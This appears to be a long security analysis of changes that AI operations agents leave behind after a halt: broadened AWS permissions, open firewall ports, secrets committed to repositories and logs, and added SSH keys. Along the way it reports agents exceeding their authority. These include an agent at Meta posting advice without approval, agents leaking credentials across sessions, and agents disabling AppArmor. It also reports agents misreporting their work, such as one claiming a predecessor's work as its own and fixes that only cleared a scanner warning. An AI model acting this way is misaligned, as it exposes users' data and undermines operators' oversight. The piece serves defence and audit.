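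The grading included three kinds of check. Functional checks test whether the service works. Durability checks test whether the repair survives a restart. Cleanup checks look for things that should no longer be there, such as old settings or files from a failed installation.

| Kind of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
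| Cleanup | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two of the 12 tasks. One recreates a real incident at a university computing center, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry, and the mismatch blocked users' traffic. The agent had to fix the mismatch, restore the services and close the incident. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks and failed only the last, because they left the marker for an open incident in place. Only one of 54 attempts removed it. In the other task, which involves Slurm, a job scheduler for large computers, the agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks (44%) and left behind installation debris and incorrect scheduler limits.

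Almost all of these leftovers are operational problems rather than security weaknesses. An open incident marker may confuse the next shift, but it doesn't give anyone access to the server. The marker and the incorrect limits also seem to have been part of the problem the agent inherited, so the checks measure whether agents finish cleaning up more than whether they reverse their own changes. The agents couldn't see the grading criteria, so in some cases they may not have known they were expected to do the extra cleanup. Two configurations did disable AppArmor, a Linux security feature, across a whole cluster, but in a task with no cleanup checks.

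Every configuration still left some cleanup undone, including the strongest, Claude Code with Fable 5, which completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Gao and colleagues trace the failures to agents "stopping at a visible success signal", a habit that would also leave a port open.

In one network task, an agent could fix the running system without saving the fix to a configuration file, and a restart would then undo it. A restart would also undo a loosened security setting that exists only in the running system. But many servers run for months between restarts, and restarting a server doesn't undo changes to a cloud firewall rule or an IAM policy.

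### What the next person or agent inherits

After a halt, the firewall rule still allows connections to port 22 from every address. The agent opened the port for one file transfer and meant to close it at 14:40, but those details were in its conversation, not in the rule, and the final report may not mention the port at all. An administrator who finds the rule a month later can't easily tell whether it was a forgotten shortcut or a deliberate decision, and may leave it alone for fear of breaking something.

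The conversation may still be saved after the agent is stopped. According to Anthropic's documentation, resuming a saved session restores the files the agent read and the actions it took, so an operator who kept the session's identifier can review them. But a long session can lose details even before it ends. When the conversation approaches the model's size limit, the program replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit early instructions such as "close the port when you're done".

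Often the agent that takes over has only the files to work from. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), OpenAI's Codex sometimes crashed or froze during long runs. A supervisor program restarted it in a new conversation, and it had to work out the situation from its workspace.

KC and Budathoki measured the work involved in such a takeover in *Handoff Debt* (2026). They interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 programming tasks, at points such as its first edit, and gave the unfinished work to a second agent. Some successors got only the files, and others also got the first agent's full log or a set of notes. The three successor models needed a median of 99, 49 and 175 steps with the files alone, and 41, 21 and 73 when they also had the log. Notes reduced the number of steps by less, between 20% and 46%.

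Successors without a log needed the most steps when the first agent had just changed something in response to a failed test. The files didn't show what had failed or why the agent had made the edit. Agents also tend to loosen security after an error. The problem may be even worse on servers, because a programmer can rerun the tests to find out what an edit was for, but few companies have a test that fails when a port is open for no reason.

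A successor may also assume that the inherited work is correct. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 states that earlier agents left behind after declaring a task complete, although hidden tests still failed. The earlier agent had changed a code repository in 165 of them and a whole machine, including installed software and running programs, in the other 33. Five newer agents then received the same request with no hint of the earlier attempt. For comparison, they also attempted each task from a clean start.

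Every agent succeeded less often when it started from inherited work than from a clean start. Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on the repository tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on the machine tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, solved 72.2% of the repository tasks from a clean start and 20.0% from inherited work. Success rates fell even though the median inherited repository already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

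Li and colleagues call the pattern acceptance bias, meaning that an agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work, without checking that work against the request. On the repository tasks, every successor looked at the inherited changes, and none threw them away and started again. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing any files. It then described the earlier agent's work as its own. When it had worked from a clean start, the same model had passed all 11 of the tests that the inherited code failed.

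In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, GPT-6 Sol identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to repair it, while three of the other agents each did so in at most two. Its success rate on the repository tasks still fell by 32 points, so it often noticed a fault without managing to fix it.

The earlier agents in *SWE-Residual* had finished rather than been stopped, and the hidden faults were mostly in code. Nobody has run the experiment with an open port or an overbroad policy. The successors were working on the same request as their predecessor, an advantage that a later operations agent would probably lack. An agent asked next month to make the backup run faster has no particular reason to look at the firewall. If it does look, it may well take the open port for part of the design. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of command-line agents,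 describes the same trade-off in general terms: a persistent workspace lets agents build on earlier progress, but it can also carry earlier errors forward.

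## Broadened permissions and opened network ports

The first two changes in the invented example were a storage policy at 14:05 and a firewall rule that opened a port at 14:09. The policy controls what an identity may do inside the cloud account, and the firewall rule controls who can connect to the server.

### How AWS judges a request

To write a file to a bucket, a program sends AWS a request signed with an identity's credentials. AWS then looks for policies that apply. A policy consists of statements, and *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists four parts of each statement: an identity, an action, a resource and an effect, which is either "allow" or "deny". If the policy is attached to an identity, its statements don't need to name that identity.

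A statement can also include a condition. One sample policy in AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* lets a user hand over any role, but only to EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers.

AWS denies every request by default, so a request succeeds only if some policy allows it (AWS, 2025). A policy statement that explicitly denies the request overrides any statement that allows it. The account's root user, its original owner login, is the only identity that starts with full access.

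Several policies usually apply to the same request. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how they combine. Permissions from policies on the identity and policies on the resource add up. Two other kinds of policy set limits: a permissions boundary is a ceiling for one identity, and an organization policy is a ceiling for whole accounts. For a role within a single account, the result is roughly

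effective permissions = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O) − D

where I is what the identity's policies allow, R is what the resource's policies allow, B is the boundary, O is the organization's limit and D is everything explicitly denied. The symbol ∪ means "allowed by either" and ∩ means "allowed by both". If a company has set no boundary or organization policy, that term drops out. There are exceptions, such as a resource policy that names one particular session of a role, which the boundary does not limit.

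Permissions add up, so an engineer can't repair the 14:05 change by attaching a narrower policy to the job alongside the wide one. The wide policy would still allow everything until someone removed it or overrode it with a denial or a cap on the job's permissions.

### The narrow policy and the wildcard

Suppose the backup job only has to write files to one folder in one bucket. This statement would be enough:

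```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-backups/nightly/*"
}
```

The agent attached this one instead:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

S3 is Amazon's storage service, and the asterisk is a wildcard, which matches anything. In the narrow policy it stands for any file name in the folder. In the agent's policy, one asterisk covers every S3 action, of which Yeboah-Duako and Datta count more than a hundred, and the other covers every bucket in the account. The backup succeeds with either policy. The second also lets the job:

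- read every file in every bucket, including customer records and any stored passwords
- overwrite or delete those files, including older backups
- delete whole buckets
- make a private bucket public
- turn off a bucket's access logs, or the versioning that keeps old copies of files
- give another AWS account access by editing a bucket's own policy

The last of these could persist after the repair. If someone uses the wildcard to add an outside account to a bucket's policy, that account keeps its access after an administrator removes the wildcard from the job.

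The agent could have widened only the allowed actions or only the allowed buckets. With `s3:PutObject` on every bucket, the job could overwrite files anywhere but not read them. With `s3:*` on the backup bucket alone, it could destroy the backups but not touch customer records. Because the agent widened both, the job can take any S3 action on any bucket. It still can't create users or change IAM policies, which a wildcard for all actions on all services would allow.

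### Shared roles

Programs on AWS usually get their permissions from a role, an identity that a program takes on to obtain temporary credentials. An EC2 server can have only one role at a time, and AWS notes that all applications on the server share it. One role can also serve many servers, and according to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a change to the role applies to all of them.

The agent's command at 14:05 may therefore have affected much more than the backup. If 12 servers use the job's role and each runs four programs, 48 programs can now read and delete the company's files. One of them may be the public website, which is far easier for an outsider to attack than a backup job.

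Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a small, real task-management application whose five functions use the same database table. All five share one policy with six permissions, though each function needs only one permission. That makes 30 grants when five would be enough, and an attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could also delete them. Separate roles avoid this, and AWS offers them for programs that run in its container service.

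Temporary credentials don't limit the damage much. AWS replaces a server's credentials before they expire, so a valid set is always available. Whenever a program uses the credentials, AWS checks the policies of the role they represent. An attacker who copies one set loses access when it expires, but the programs on the server keep the wider access as long as the policy that grants it stays attached to the role.

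If an agent adds permissions to a backup job's role, deleting the agent doesn't revoke them, because the policy that grants them is attached to that role. If the agent had added permissions only to its own role, deleting the agent's role would revoke them.

AWS recommends putting permissions boundaries on agents' roles, so that an agent's permissions stay limited even if someone changes its other policies. A boundary can also stop the agent from editing other roles if it leaves out the IAM actions needed to do so. But it limits only the agent's own role, so a wildcard permission the agent has already attached to the backup job's role keeps working.

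To use a wildcard policy, an attacker must first act as the role, for instance by exploiting a flaw in one of its programs, slipping malicious code into a library the program uses, or stealing the role's credentials. Even then, the attacker can't get access that another policy denies or that exceeds a limit on the role's permissions. If the files are encrypted with a separately managed key, S3 permissions alone aren't enough to read them. According to AWS, the key's own policy must also explicitly allow access.

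Broadened permissions can also lead to accidental damage, without any attacker. A clean-up script with the wrong bucket name would have failed with a permission error before 14:05, but after that it would delete the files.

### What an open port admits

AWS's usual firewall for a server is a security group, a list of rules about which traffic may reach the server. Each rule for incoming traffic gives a protocol, a port (a number that identifies which program a connection is for) and a source (a range of internet addresses).

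Suppose the company's office uses the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113. The table compares a rule for the office with the agent's rule.

| Rule | Protocol | Port | Source | Addresses admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | TCP | 22 | 203.0.113.0/24 | 256 |
| The agent's rule | TCP | 22 | 0.0.0.0/0 | 4,294,967,296 |

An address in IPv4, the older and still very common addressing system, has 32 bits. The number after the slash is how many of those bits, counting from the left, must match, so a range ending in /n contains 2^(32−n) addresses. With /24, eight bits are free, which gives 2^8 = 256 addresses. With /0, no bits have to match, so the rule admits every IPv4 address. The equivalent in IPv6, the newer system, is ::/0, and a rule for one system doesn't open the other.

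For SSH, AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases* recommends allowing connections from the address of the administrator's own computer or a range of addresses in the local network. Tenable's *6.3 Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0*, a configuration check from a security company, also advises against unrestricted access to remote administration ports. But 0.0.0.0/0 is normal on ports 80 and 443 for a public website, because it has to accept visitors from anywhere. A reviewer needs to check the port as well as the source, and to know what the server is for.

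As with policies, adding a narrower security group rule doesn't cancel a wide one, because these rules can only allow traffic. Someone has to delete the agent's rule, and some open connections may continue even after that.

### When the port is reachable

Opening a port in the firewall does nothing unless a program is listening on it. The program also has to listen on the right network interface (one of the server's connections to a network). A program that listens only on 127.0.0.1, the server's address for itself, accepts connections only from the same machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all of the server's IPv4 interfaces. Firewall rules use a confusingly similar notation for the caller's addresses, but here it refers to the server's own.

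Administrators often have a good reason to make a program listen on all interfaces. For example, a PostgreSQL database may do this so that a website on another server in the same private network can reach it, while a firewall blocks everyone else. If an agent then opens port 5432, PostgreSQL's default, to 0.0.0.0/0 (every IPv4 address) in the firewall, the database can become reachable from the internet even though its own settings haven't changed. AWS advises opening database ports only to a specific address range or to the group of servers that need the database.

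Several other things must be true before an outsider can use the port, as AWS's *Configuration for internet access* and related AWS guidance explain.

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The server's part of the network has a route to an internet gateway | Traffic can't travel directly between the server and the internet |
| The server has a public address | Outsiders have no address to connect to |
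| The network's own access list and any firewall on the server allow the traffic | A second filter blocks the connection |
| A program is listening on the port and on the right interface | The connection fails |
| The caller has a valid login, or the program has a flaw | The caller gets no further than the login |

The same rule can thus be serious on one server and nearly harmless on another, depending largely on how the company built its network. According to AWS's *Enable internet access for a VPC using an internet gateway*, the private network that comes with an AWS account has a gateway and a route to it, while a network that a customer creates has neither until someone adds them. Even if the server has no public address, the rule can still matter because 0.0.0.0/0 includes private addresses, so any machine that can reach the server through the company's internal network may now try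 to log in.

If the server in the invented example has a public address, the last condition is the main remaining protection, because SSH normally listens on all interfaces. Anyone holding the key that the agent adds at 14:11 can get past that protection from anywhere. Under the office-only rule, they would also have needed access to the office network.

These conditions can also change after the agent is stopped. An agent might open a database port in the firewall to fix a failed connection, when the connection failed because the database listened only on 127.0.0.1. Opening the port doesn't help, so the agent tries something else but leaves the rule in place. Six months later, an engineer has a legitimate reason to make the database listen on all interfaces and doesn't check the firewall, so the old rule now exposes the database to the network.

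### Broad grants are common

Yeboah-Duako and Datta give good reason to doubt that the agent's storage policy would stand out to an administrator who came across it. They studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs called functions without the customer having to manage a server. They collected the applications from GitHub in October 2025 and wrote a tool that works out from the code which permissions each function needs, then compares them with the function's policies. The study covers application policies in general and doesn't deal with operations agents.

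In 79.8% of the applications, at least one policy used a wildcard for resources. Only 6.6% followed the recommended practice of using a separate policy for every function, while 88.6% used one policy for all of them.

The 79.8% figure includes some reasonable policies, because it counts wildcards limited to a folder or a naming pattern, like the one in the narrow backup policy above. Of the applications, 354 (45%) used a bare asterisk for resources, which covers everything in the account. The agent's policy combines that asterisk with a wildcard for all actions within one service, and 114 applications (14%) did the same.

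The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4. A few very broad policies account for most of that gap. The 184 applications with wildcards for actions held 98% of all the permissions granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The tool estimated that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. It can miss permissions that a program uses indirectly, which would overstate the excess in some applications. But when the researchers ran several applications with the reduced permissions, they traced only one failure to a permission the tool had wrongly removed.

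If a company's 100 applications resembled this sample, a search for policies like the agent's would find about 14 applications besides the backup job, and a search for any resource wildcard would find about 80. The administrator would have to find out which of these permissions anyone still needs, perhaps by checking which ones the programs use. The real numbers could be lower, since commercial systems may be tidier than open-source projects, but an agent's broad policy would probably not look unusual in many accounts.

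Similar problems show up in Terraform, a widely used tool for infrastructure as code. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) cites a survey that found administrator access by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories examined. The paper also tests three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on fixing security problems that a scanner had flagged. In nine cases, the fix cleared the scanner's warning but left in place a grant covering every resource. Newer models may do better, but an administrator who asks an agent to clean up a policy should still read the new policy as well as the scan result.

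### Default roles for agents

Some agents have overly broad permissions before they run any commands. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The toolkit can create an agent's role automatically, which AWS describes as an instant setup where one command creates everything the developer needs.

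The automatically created role had wildcards for resources in several places. An agent with this role could read the stored memories of every other agent in the account, download any container image (the packaged software a container starts from), and run code through tools that might have more permissions than the agent itself. Reading another agent's memory also required its identifier, but Unit 42 found one in an image the role could download.

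Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It also told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". A developer who tries out an agent and then puts it into service still has to remember to replace a role that works.

A default role comes from a setup tool, so it isn't a change the agent left behind, but it can make those changes worse. An agent that can start other agents may cause changes that its own permissions wouldn't allow, and the other agents may keep running after the first one is stopped.

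### The 2026 incident at Meta

An agent can also lead to wider access without changing anything itself. This happened at Meta in March 2026, as The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported, based on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

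The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. Some of it was wrong. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that for almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

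An employee made the change that exposed the data, although headlines described a rogue agent. A Meta spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. Meta has an obvious interest in this account, but press reports also say that an employee carried out the agent's advice. The advice may not have been the only cause, since Engadget reports that Meta's internal review found other, unspecified issues. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

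The Meta incident shows how the kind of unsafe advice Jha and colleagues recorded can lead to a real exposure. Once the answer was on the forum, stopping the agent would not have prevented the change.

The exposure lasted less than two hours. This is weak evidence of how long such exposures usually last, because a company can report only the ones it notices.

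## Secrets in repositories and logs, and added SSH keys

An administrator can remove a broad policy or a firewall rule in one place. The agent's commit of the database password at 14:20 is harder to undo, because anyone with a copy of the password can log in. Anyone who holds the private key matching the SSH key added at 14:11 can also log in. An intruder with either credential doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, and the login looks much like a legitimate one.

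### From an environment variable into the repository

Programs often read passwords from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the passwords out of the code. On a developer's machine, the values are usually stored in a file named `.env`. Most projects list `.env` in `.gitignore`, a file that specifies what Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, should leave out of the repository.

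An agent can defeat this arrangement without meaning to. According to Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for software development, coding assistants read the whole project to understand it, including `.env`, and can copy a live token into new code. `.gitignore` can't prevent that, because it excludes files by name, whatever the remaining files contain. In the invented example, the script needed the first of these two commands, and the agent wrote the second:

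```
pg_dump "postgresql://backup:$DB_PASSWORD@db.internal/orders"
pg_dump "postgresql://backup:k7Rw-example@db.internal/orders"
```

Both make the same backup. The second also works on a machine where nobody has set the variable, so an agent that has just seen an error about a missing variable has a reason to choose it.

The agent then commits the script. A commit records the state of the project's files and a link to the previous commit, so the repository keeps every earlier version. If a colleague spots the password the next morning and puts the variable back, the clean script goes into a new commit. The 14:20 commit still contains the password, and anyone who can read the repository can display it with one command.

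By then other copies probably exist. A clone is a copy of a repository on someone's computer, normally with its full history. If eight colleagues fetched the latest changes overnight, the password is on eight more machines. A fork is a copy under another account on a hosting service such as GitHub. When the fork's owner merges in the clean version, the old commit containing the password stays in the fork's history.

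The company can rewrite the repository's history to remove the 14:20 commit, then replace the shared version with a force push. Any existing clones or forks that contain the commit will keep it, and the hosting service may too. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how the researcher Sharon Brizinov scanned every force push on public GitHub since 2020. A public archive had logged the commits developers were trying to remove, and Brizinov earned $25,000 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from the secrets in them. The scan wasn't limited to developers who used agents. Private repositories have no such public archive, so fewer people can get to their old commits.

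| Copy of the password | After someone deletes the line | After someone rewrites the history |
|---|---|---|
| Current version of the script | Gone | Gone |
| Earlier commit in the shared repository | Still there | Off the branch, but the host may keep it |
| Colleagues' clones | Still there | Still there until each colleague replaces the clone |
| Forks | Still there | Still there |
| Build logs | Still there | Still there |
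| Agent transcripts outside the repository | Still there | Still there |

Deleting the line is still worthwhile because it keeps the next reader from coming across the password. But only rotating the password makes all the copies useless, and many leaked secrets keep working for years because nobody rotates them.

### Build logs, transcripts and saved commands

The password can also leak through build logs, even if it is never written in the code. When someone pushes a commit, a build server usually tests it and saves the output. If the script runs with shell tracing on, the shell prints each command before running it, with the variables filled in. The password then appears in the log even if the backup command reads it from a variable. Many build services black out passwords that someone has registered with them, but not unregistered ones.

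An agent may list its environment variables to find out quickly why a login failed, which prints any secrets stored in them. One agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment exposed an unrelated API key this way. The output becomes part of the conversation, which many agent programs save to a file on disk, and the file remains after the agent is stopped.

A single secret can end up in many places. In November 2025, attackers used malicious software packages to steal credentials from the machines that installed them, in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2.0. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyzed data from 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places per secret. Build and deployment servers made up 59% of the machines, so a company that checks only its developers' laptops would miss most of these machines.

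Claude Code could also expose secrets through its saved command permissions. Before running a new command, it asks the developer for permission, and one option is to always allow that command. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) explains that choosing this option writes the exact command, including any password in it, to a hidden file. That file can end up in the repository or, as the title indicates, in a published software package.

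A security professional writing for ironPeak found such a file, containing database passwords and API keys, in a project's Git history. The writer had passed these secrets to commands as environment variables, which is normally the careful way. Such files usually end up in a repository through `git add .`, which many developers run out of habit and which adds every new file Git hasn't been told to ignore.

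The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials from approved commands in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a partial breakdown, with 1,122 in the local settings file and another 1,160 in Git history, shared settings files and chat transcripts stored in repositories. A search of current local settings would therefore miss about half of the credentials. The leaks are partly human mistakes, because a person approved each command and a person usually committed the file, but few people would expect choosing "don't ask again" to save a password.

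Developers also write instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project, and sometimes put keys in them. Radware's *The New .env* reports production database logins, payment service keys and access tokens in such files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in the project's other documentation, so a developer who cleans up the setup guide would usually miss it.

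Other copies leave the company, because most agents send what they read to a model provider. Roleke tested this by placing a logging program between two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and their providers. The test used six projects with realistic fake secrets in the usual places, and one prompt asked the agents to look around the code and help with the setup. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The prompt gave the agents a reason to open the configuration files, so a narrower task might expose less.

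What happens to such secrets depends on the service. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent roughly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Outsiders opened the addresses and tried the AWS credentials. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had broken into some providers, and that some companies running models for online marketplaces had read customers' prompts without authorization. A company can't search a provider's systems for its own password, so it has to assume a copy may exist there, even though the test doesn't show that every provider leaks.

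GitGuardian says that about 28% of leaked-secret incidents begin entirely outside repositories, in chat messages, tickets and shared documents. People often paste passwords there during urgent troubleshooting. An operations agent could also include a password when it posts a summary of its repair to a ticket, although GitGuardian's figure isn't about agents.

### GitGuardian's leak rates

GitGuardian's 2026 report counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that Claude Code helped write, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These are the best-known figures on agents and secrets, but GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. The total is plausible, but the comparison is harder to interpret.

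The percentages probably don't measure the share of commits that leak something. GitGuardian counted about 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, and

28.65 million / 1.94 billion ≈ 1.48%,

which matches the 1.5% baseline. The rate therefore seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits. One commit can contain several secrets, and a big commit has more room for them than a small one. If Claude Code's commits contained twice as much new code as the average commit, they would leak about twice as many secrets even if each line were no riskier.

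An agent's commits can also be hard to recognize. Claude Code normally adds a line naming itself as co-author, but a developer can turn this off or copy the code into their own commit. A count based on these labels misses those commits and leaves them in the baseline, along with the work of every other AI tool.

The baseline also includes the labelled Claude Code commits themselves. If they made up 5% of all commits, a share chosen only for illustration, the leak rate of the other 95% would be

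(1.5 − 0.05 × 3.2) / 0.95 ≈ 1.41%.

This would make the gap slightly wider than GitGuardian's figures suggest. The figures still wouldn't compare AI with people, because GitGuardian never measured a group of developers working without AI. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless says that AI tools doubled the leak rate "compared to human developers".

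The users and their projects differ too. Someone building a first app on several AI services handles more keys than an experienced programmer correcting a manual. Leaked keys for AI services rose 81% in 2025, to about 1.28 million, and people who code with Claude are presumably more likely than average to be building something that needs such keys. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish.

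According to GitGuardian, public commits grew by 43% in 2025 and leaked secrets by 34%. The number of secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6% (1.34 / 1.43 ≈ 0.94), even though coding agents became common that year. The total number of leaked secrets still rose because people committed so much more code.

A fair test would compare the same developers on similar tasks, with and without an agent, and count secrets per line as well as per commit. Until someone does that, the 3.2% figure is a good reason to scan an agent's commits before they leave the machine, but it doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks. The figure also describes public code, while an operations agent will mostly work in internal repositories, which GitGuardian found are about six times as likely to contain secrets.

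### An agent that read whole configuration files

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant responded by reading all of the computer's environment variables, and exposed live passwords. It later admitted to leaking production passwords and HR tokens, having read entire configuration files repeatedly across ten sessions.

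The first step resembles what Jha and colleagues saw after simulated file errors, but the repetition is new. Udinmwen attributes it to a lack of institutional memory, meaning the agents don't carry past warnings into later work. Ending one session therefore didn't stop the next one from reading the same files, and each session could leave another transcript containing the same passwords.

TechRadar published the article on November 22. Its tags include the security company NordLayer and AI Scout, a NordLayer product that shows companies which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered that product in October. The case probably came from NordLayer, which would have had an obvious reason to publicize it, but nobody has confirmed where it first appeared.

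The assistant's confession is weak evidence by itself, because a model can describe a leak that never happened or omit a real one. A log of the files the assistant opened and the data it sent would be much better. The case still fits well with the controlled experiments as an example of how a leak can happen.

### How an SSH key lets someone in

The key that the invented agent added at 14:11 is one of a mathematically linked pair. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a NIST guide by Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015), explains how such pairs work. The private key stays with the person or program that will log in, and the public key goes on the server, in a file that belongs to one account and is usually named `authorized_keys`.

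To log in over SSH, a client names an account and offers a public key. If that key is in the account's file of authorized keys, the server asks the client to prove that it holds the matching private key. A client that does so gets a session with all the account's permissions, so a key in root's file gives its holder full control of the machine.

The agent's addition could be a single line:

```
ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza...example backup-fix
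```

The line that adds an SSH key consists of the key type, the public key and a comment. The comment has no effect on who can log in. An administrator who finds the line a year later has only the comment, such as "backup-fix", to suggest why the key was added, and whoever wrote the line could have put anything there.

SSH also lets the author of a line limit what the key can do:

```
from="203.0.113.0/24",command="/usr/local/bin/copy-backup" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza...example backup-fix
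```

This key works only from the office's addresses and runs only one program. Ylonen and colleagues recommend both kinds of limit for automated processes. The address limit would make the open port from 14:09 much less useful to someone holding the key, because the server would refuse the key from any address outside the office. But an agent that only needs to log in has no immediate use for either limit, and a line without them is easier to write.

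The danger also depends on where the private key is. If the agent generated the pair in a temporary virtual machine whose disk is gone, there may be no private key left to steal. The line on the server would then give nobody access, though an administrator can't tell that from the line. If the private key is on a shared server, in a repository or in a saved transcript, whoever can read it there can log in, unless a passphrase protects it. People often set one, but Ylonen and colleagues note that automated processes usually keep their private keys unencrypted, because nobody is present to type a passphrase.

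An attacker can use one stolen key to reach further servers. Suppose the backup server also stores a private key that it uses to copy files to an archive server. Someone who gets in with the agent's key can take that key too and use it to log in to the archive server. Ylonen and colleagues call this pivoting and warn that in many organizations, so many servers are linked this way that an attacker who breaks into a few can reach most of them.

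### Why the key outlives the agent

Stopping the agent does not remove the SSH key it added to `authorized_keys`. Changing the account's password doesn't block the key either, because logging in with a key doesn't require that password.

Deleting the agent's account often isn't enough to remove an SSH key the agent added. The agent may have put the key in the `authorized_keys` file of root or of the account that runs the backups, where it would still allow logins to that account. Deleting the agent's account and its files removes the key only if it isn't in any other account's file.

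Disabling an account is less thorough than deleting it and can leave its SSH keys in the records. In 2024, investigators linked a persona called "Jia Tan" to a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool, and GitHub disabled the persona's account. When researchers later checked, GitHub's login service still recognized two keys connected with the persona because nobody had removed them. This doesn't show that anyone could still have used the account.

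Ylonen and colleagues describe the same danger on company servers. Many organizations require administrators to log in through a gateway that records everything they do. Someone who adds a key to an `authorized_keys` file can bypass the gateway and its recording. Companies often don't audit these files, so an added key "may remain unnoticed for years". The guide calls this a backdoor key, which fairly describes what the agent's key can do, even if the agent added it only to move a file.

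The guide's phrase about years reflects experience more than measurement. Ylonen, who co-wrote the guide with Turner and others, created SSH in 1995 and worked for SSH Communications Security. Turner worked for Venafi. Both companies sold products for managing keys. The guide is from 2015, and some companies have since moved to certificates that expire automatically, but a plain line in `authorized_keys` still has no end date unless someone adds one.

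The guide's main protection is to move the key files to a place where only root can change them. An agent with an ordinary account then can't add a key, even to its own account. This would not have stopped the invented agent, which had an administrator's credentials. The guide acknowledges that anyone or anything with root's powers can add a key to any account. It also calls for someone to approve and record the reason for each key, so that an administrator can later tell whether the key is still needed. An agent that adds a key during a repair usually skips that step.

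### Finding attackers' keys across the internet

The best measurement of leftover keys covers those that attackers add to servers so that they can return. Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025) searched the public internet for such keys in *Catch-22*. Their method relies on the fact that most SSH servers send a challenge only if the offered public key is in the account's authorized-keys file. Anyone who knows an attacker's public key can offer it to a server and learn from the reply whether the attacker has installed it there. The researchers didn't have the private keys, so they couldn't answer the challenge or log in.

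Bitdefender, a security company, supplied 52 public keys that it had found while investigating attacks. The researchers tried each key with three account names: `root`, `admin` and `udatabase`. Some servers send a challenge for any key, which would falsely suggest that the key was installed there. So the researchers first offered a newly made key that no server could have on file, and excluded the roughly 0.2% of servers that sent a challenge.

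The scans ran from April to the end of July 2024. The researchers could complete the test on about 16.9 million hosts on port 22, and they found attackers' keys on roughly one in 800 of them. Including a small number on port 2222, a common alternative, they found attackers' keys on more than 21,700 systems in 144 countries. One key accounted for 16,535 of the 22,938 matches on port 22.

The total may count some servers more than once, because one server can have several addresses. When the researchers instead counted the identity keys that servers use to prove who they are, the port 22 figure fell to 16,753. That count may be too low, because some cheap devices share an identity key. Some matches also came from Gitee, a Chinese code hosting service, where the attackers had apparently uploaded their own keys as ordinary customers rather than breaking in.

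On the other hand, the search checked for only 52 keys under three account names, and attackers use many more of both. One of the servers it found was a core router at a large internet provider in central Europe. The router presumably had professional administrators, yet nobody had noticed the added key, or at least nobody had removed it.

In a later article of the same name, Munteanu, Fiebig and colleagues (2025) report that the number of affected servers clearly fell after partner organizations notified the operators. Many operators apparently hadn't known about the keys and acted once somebody told them.

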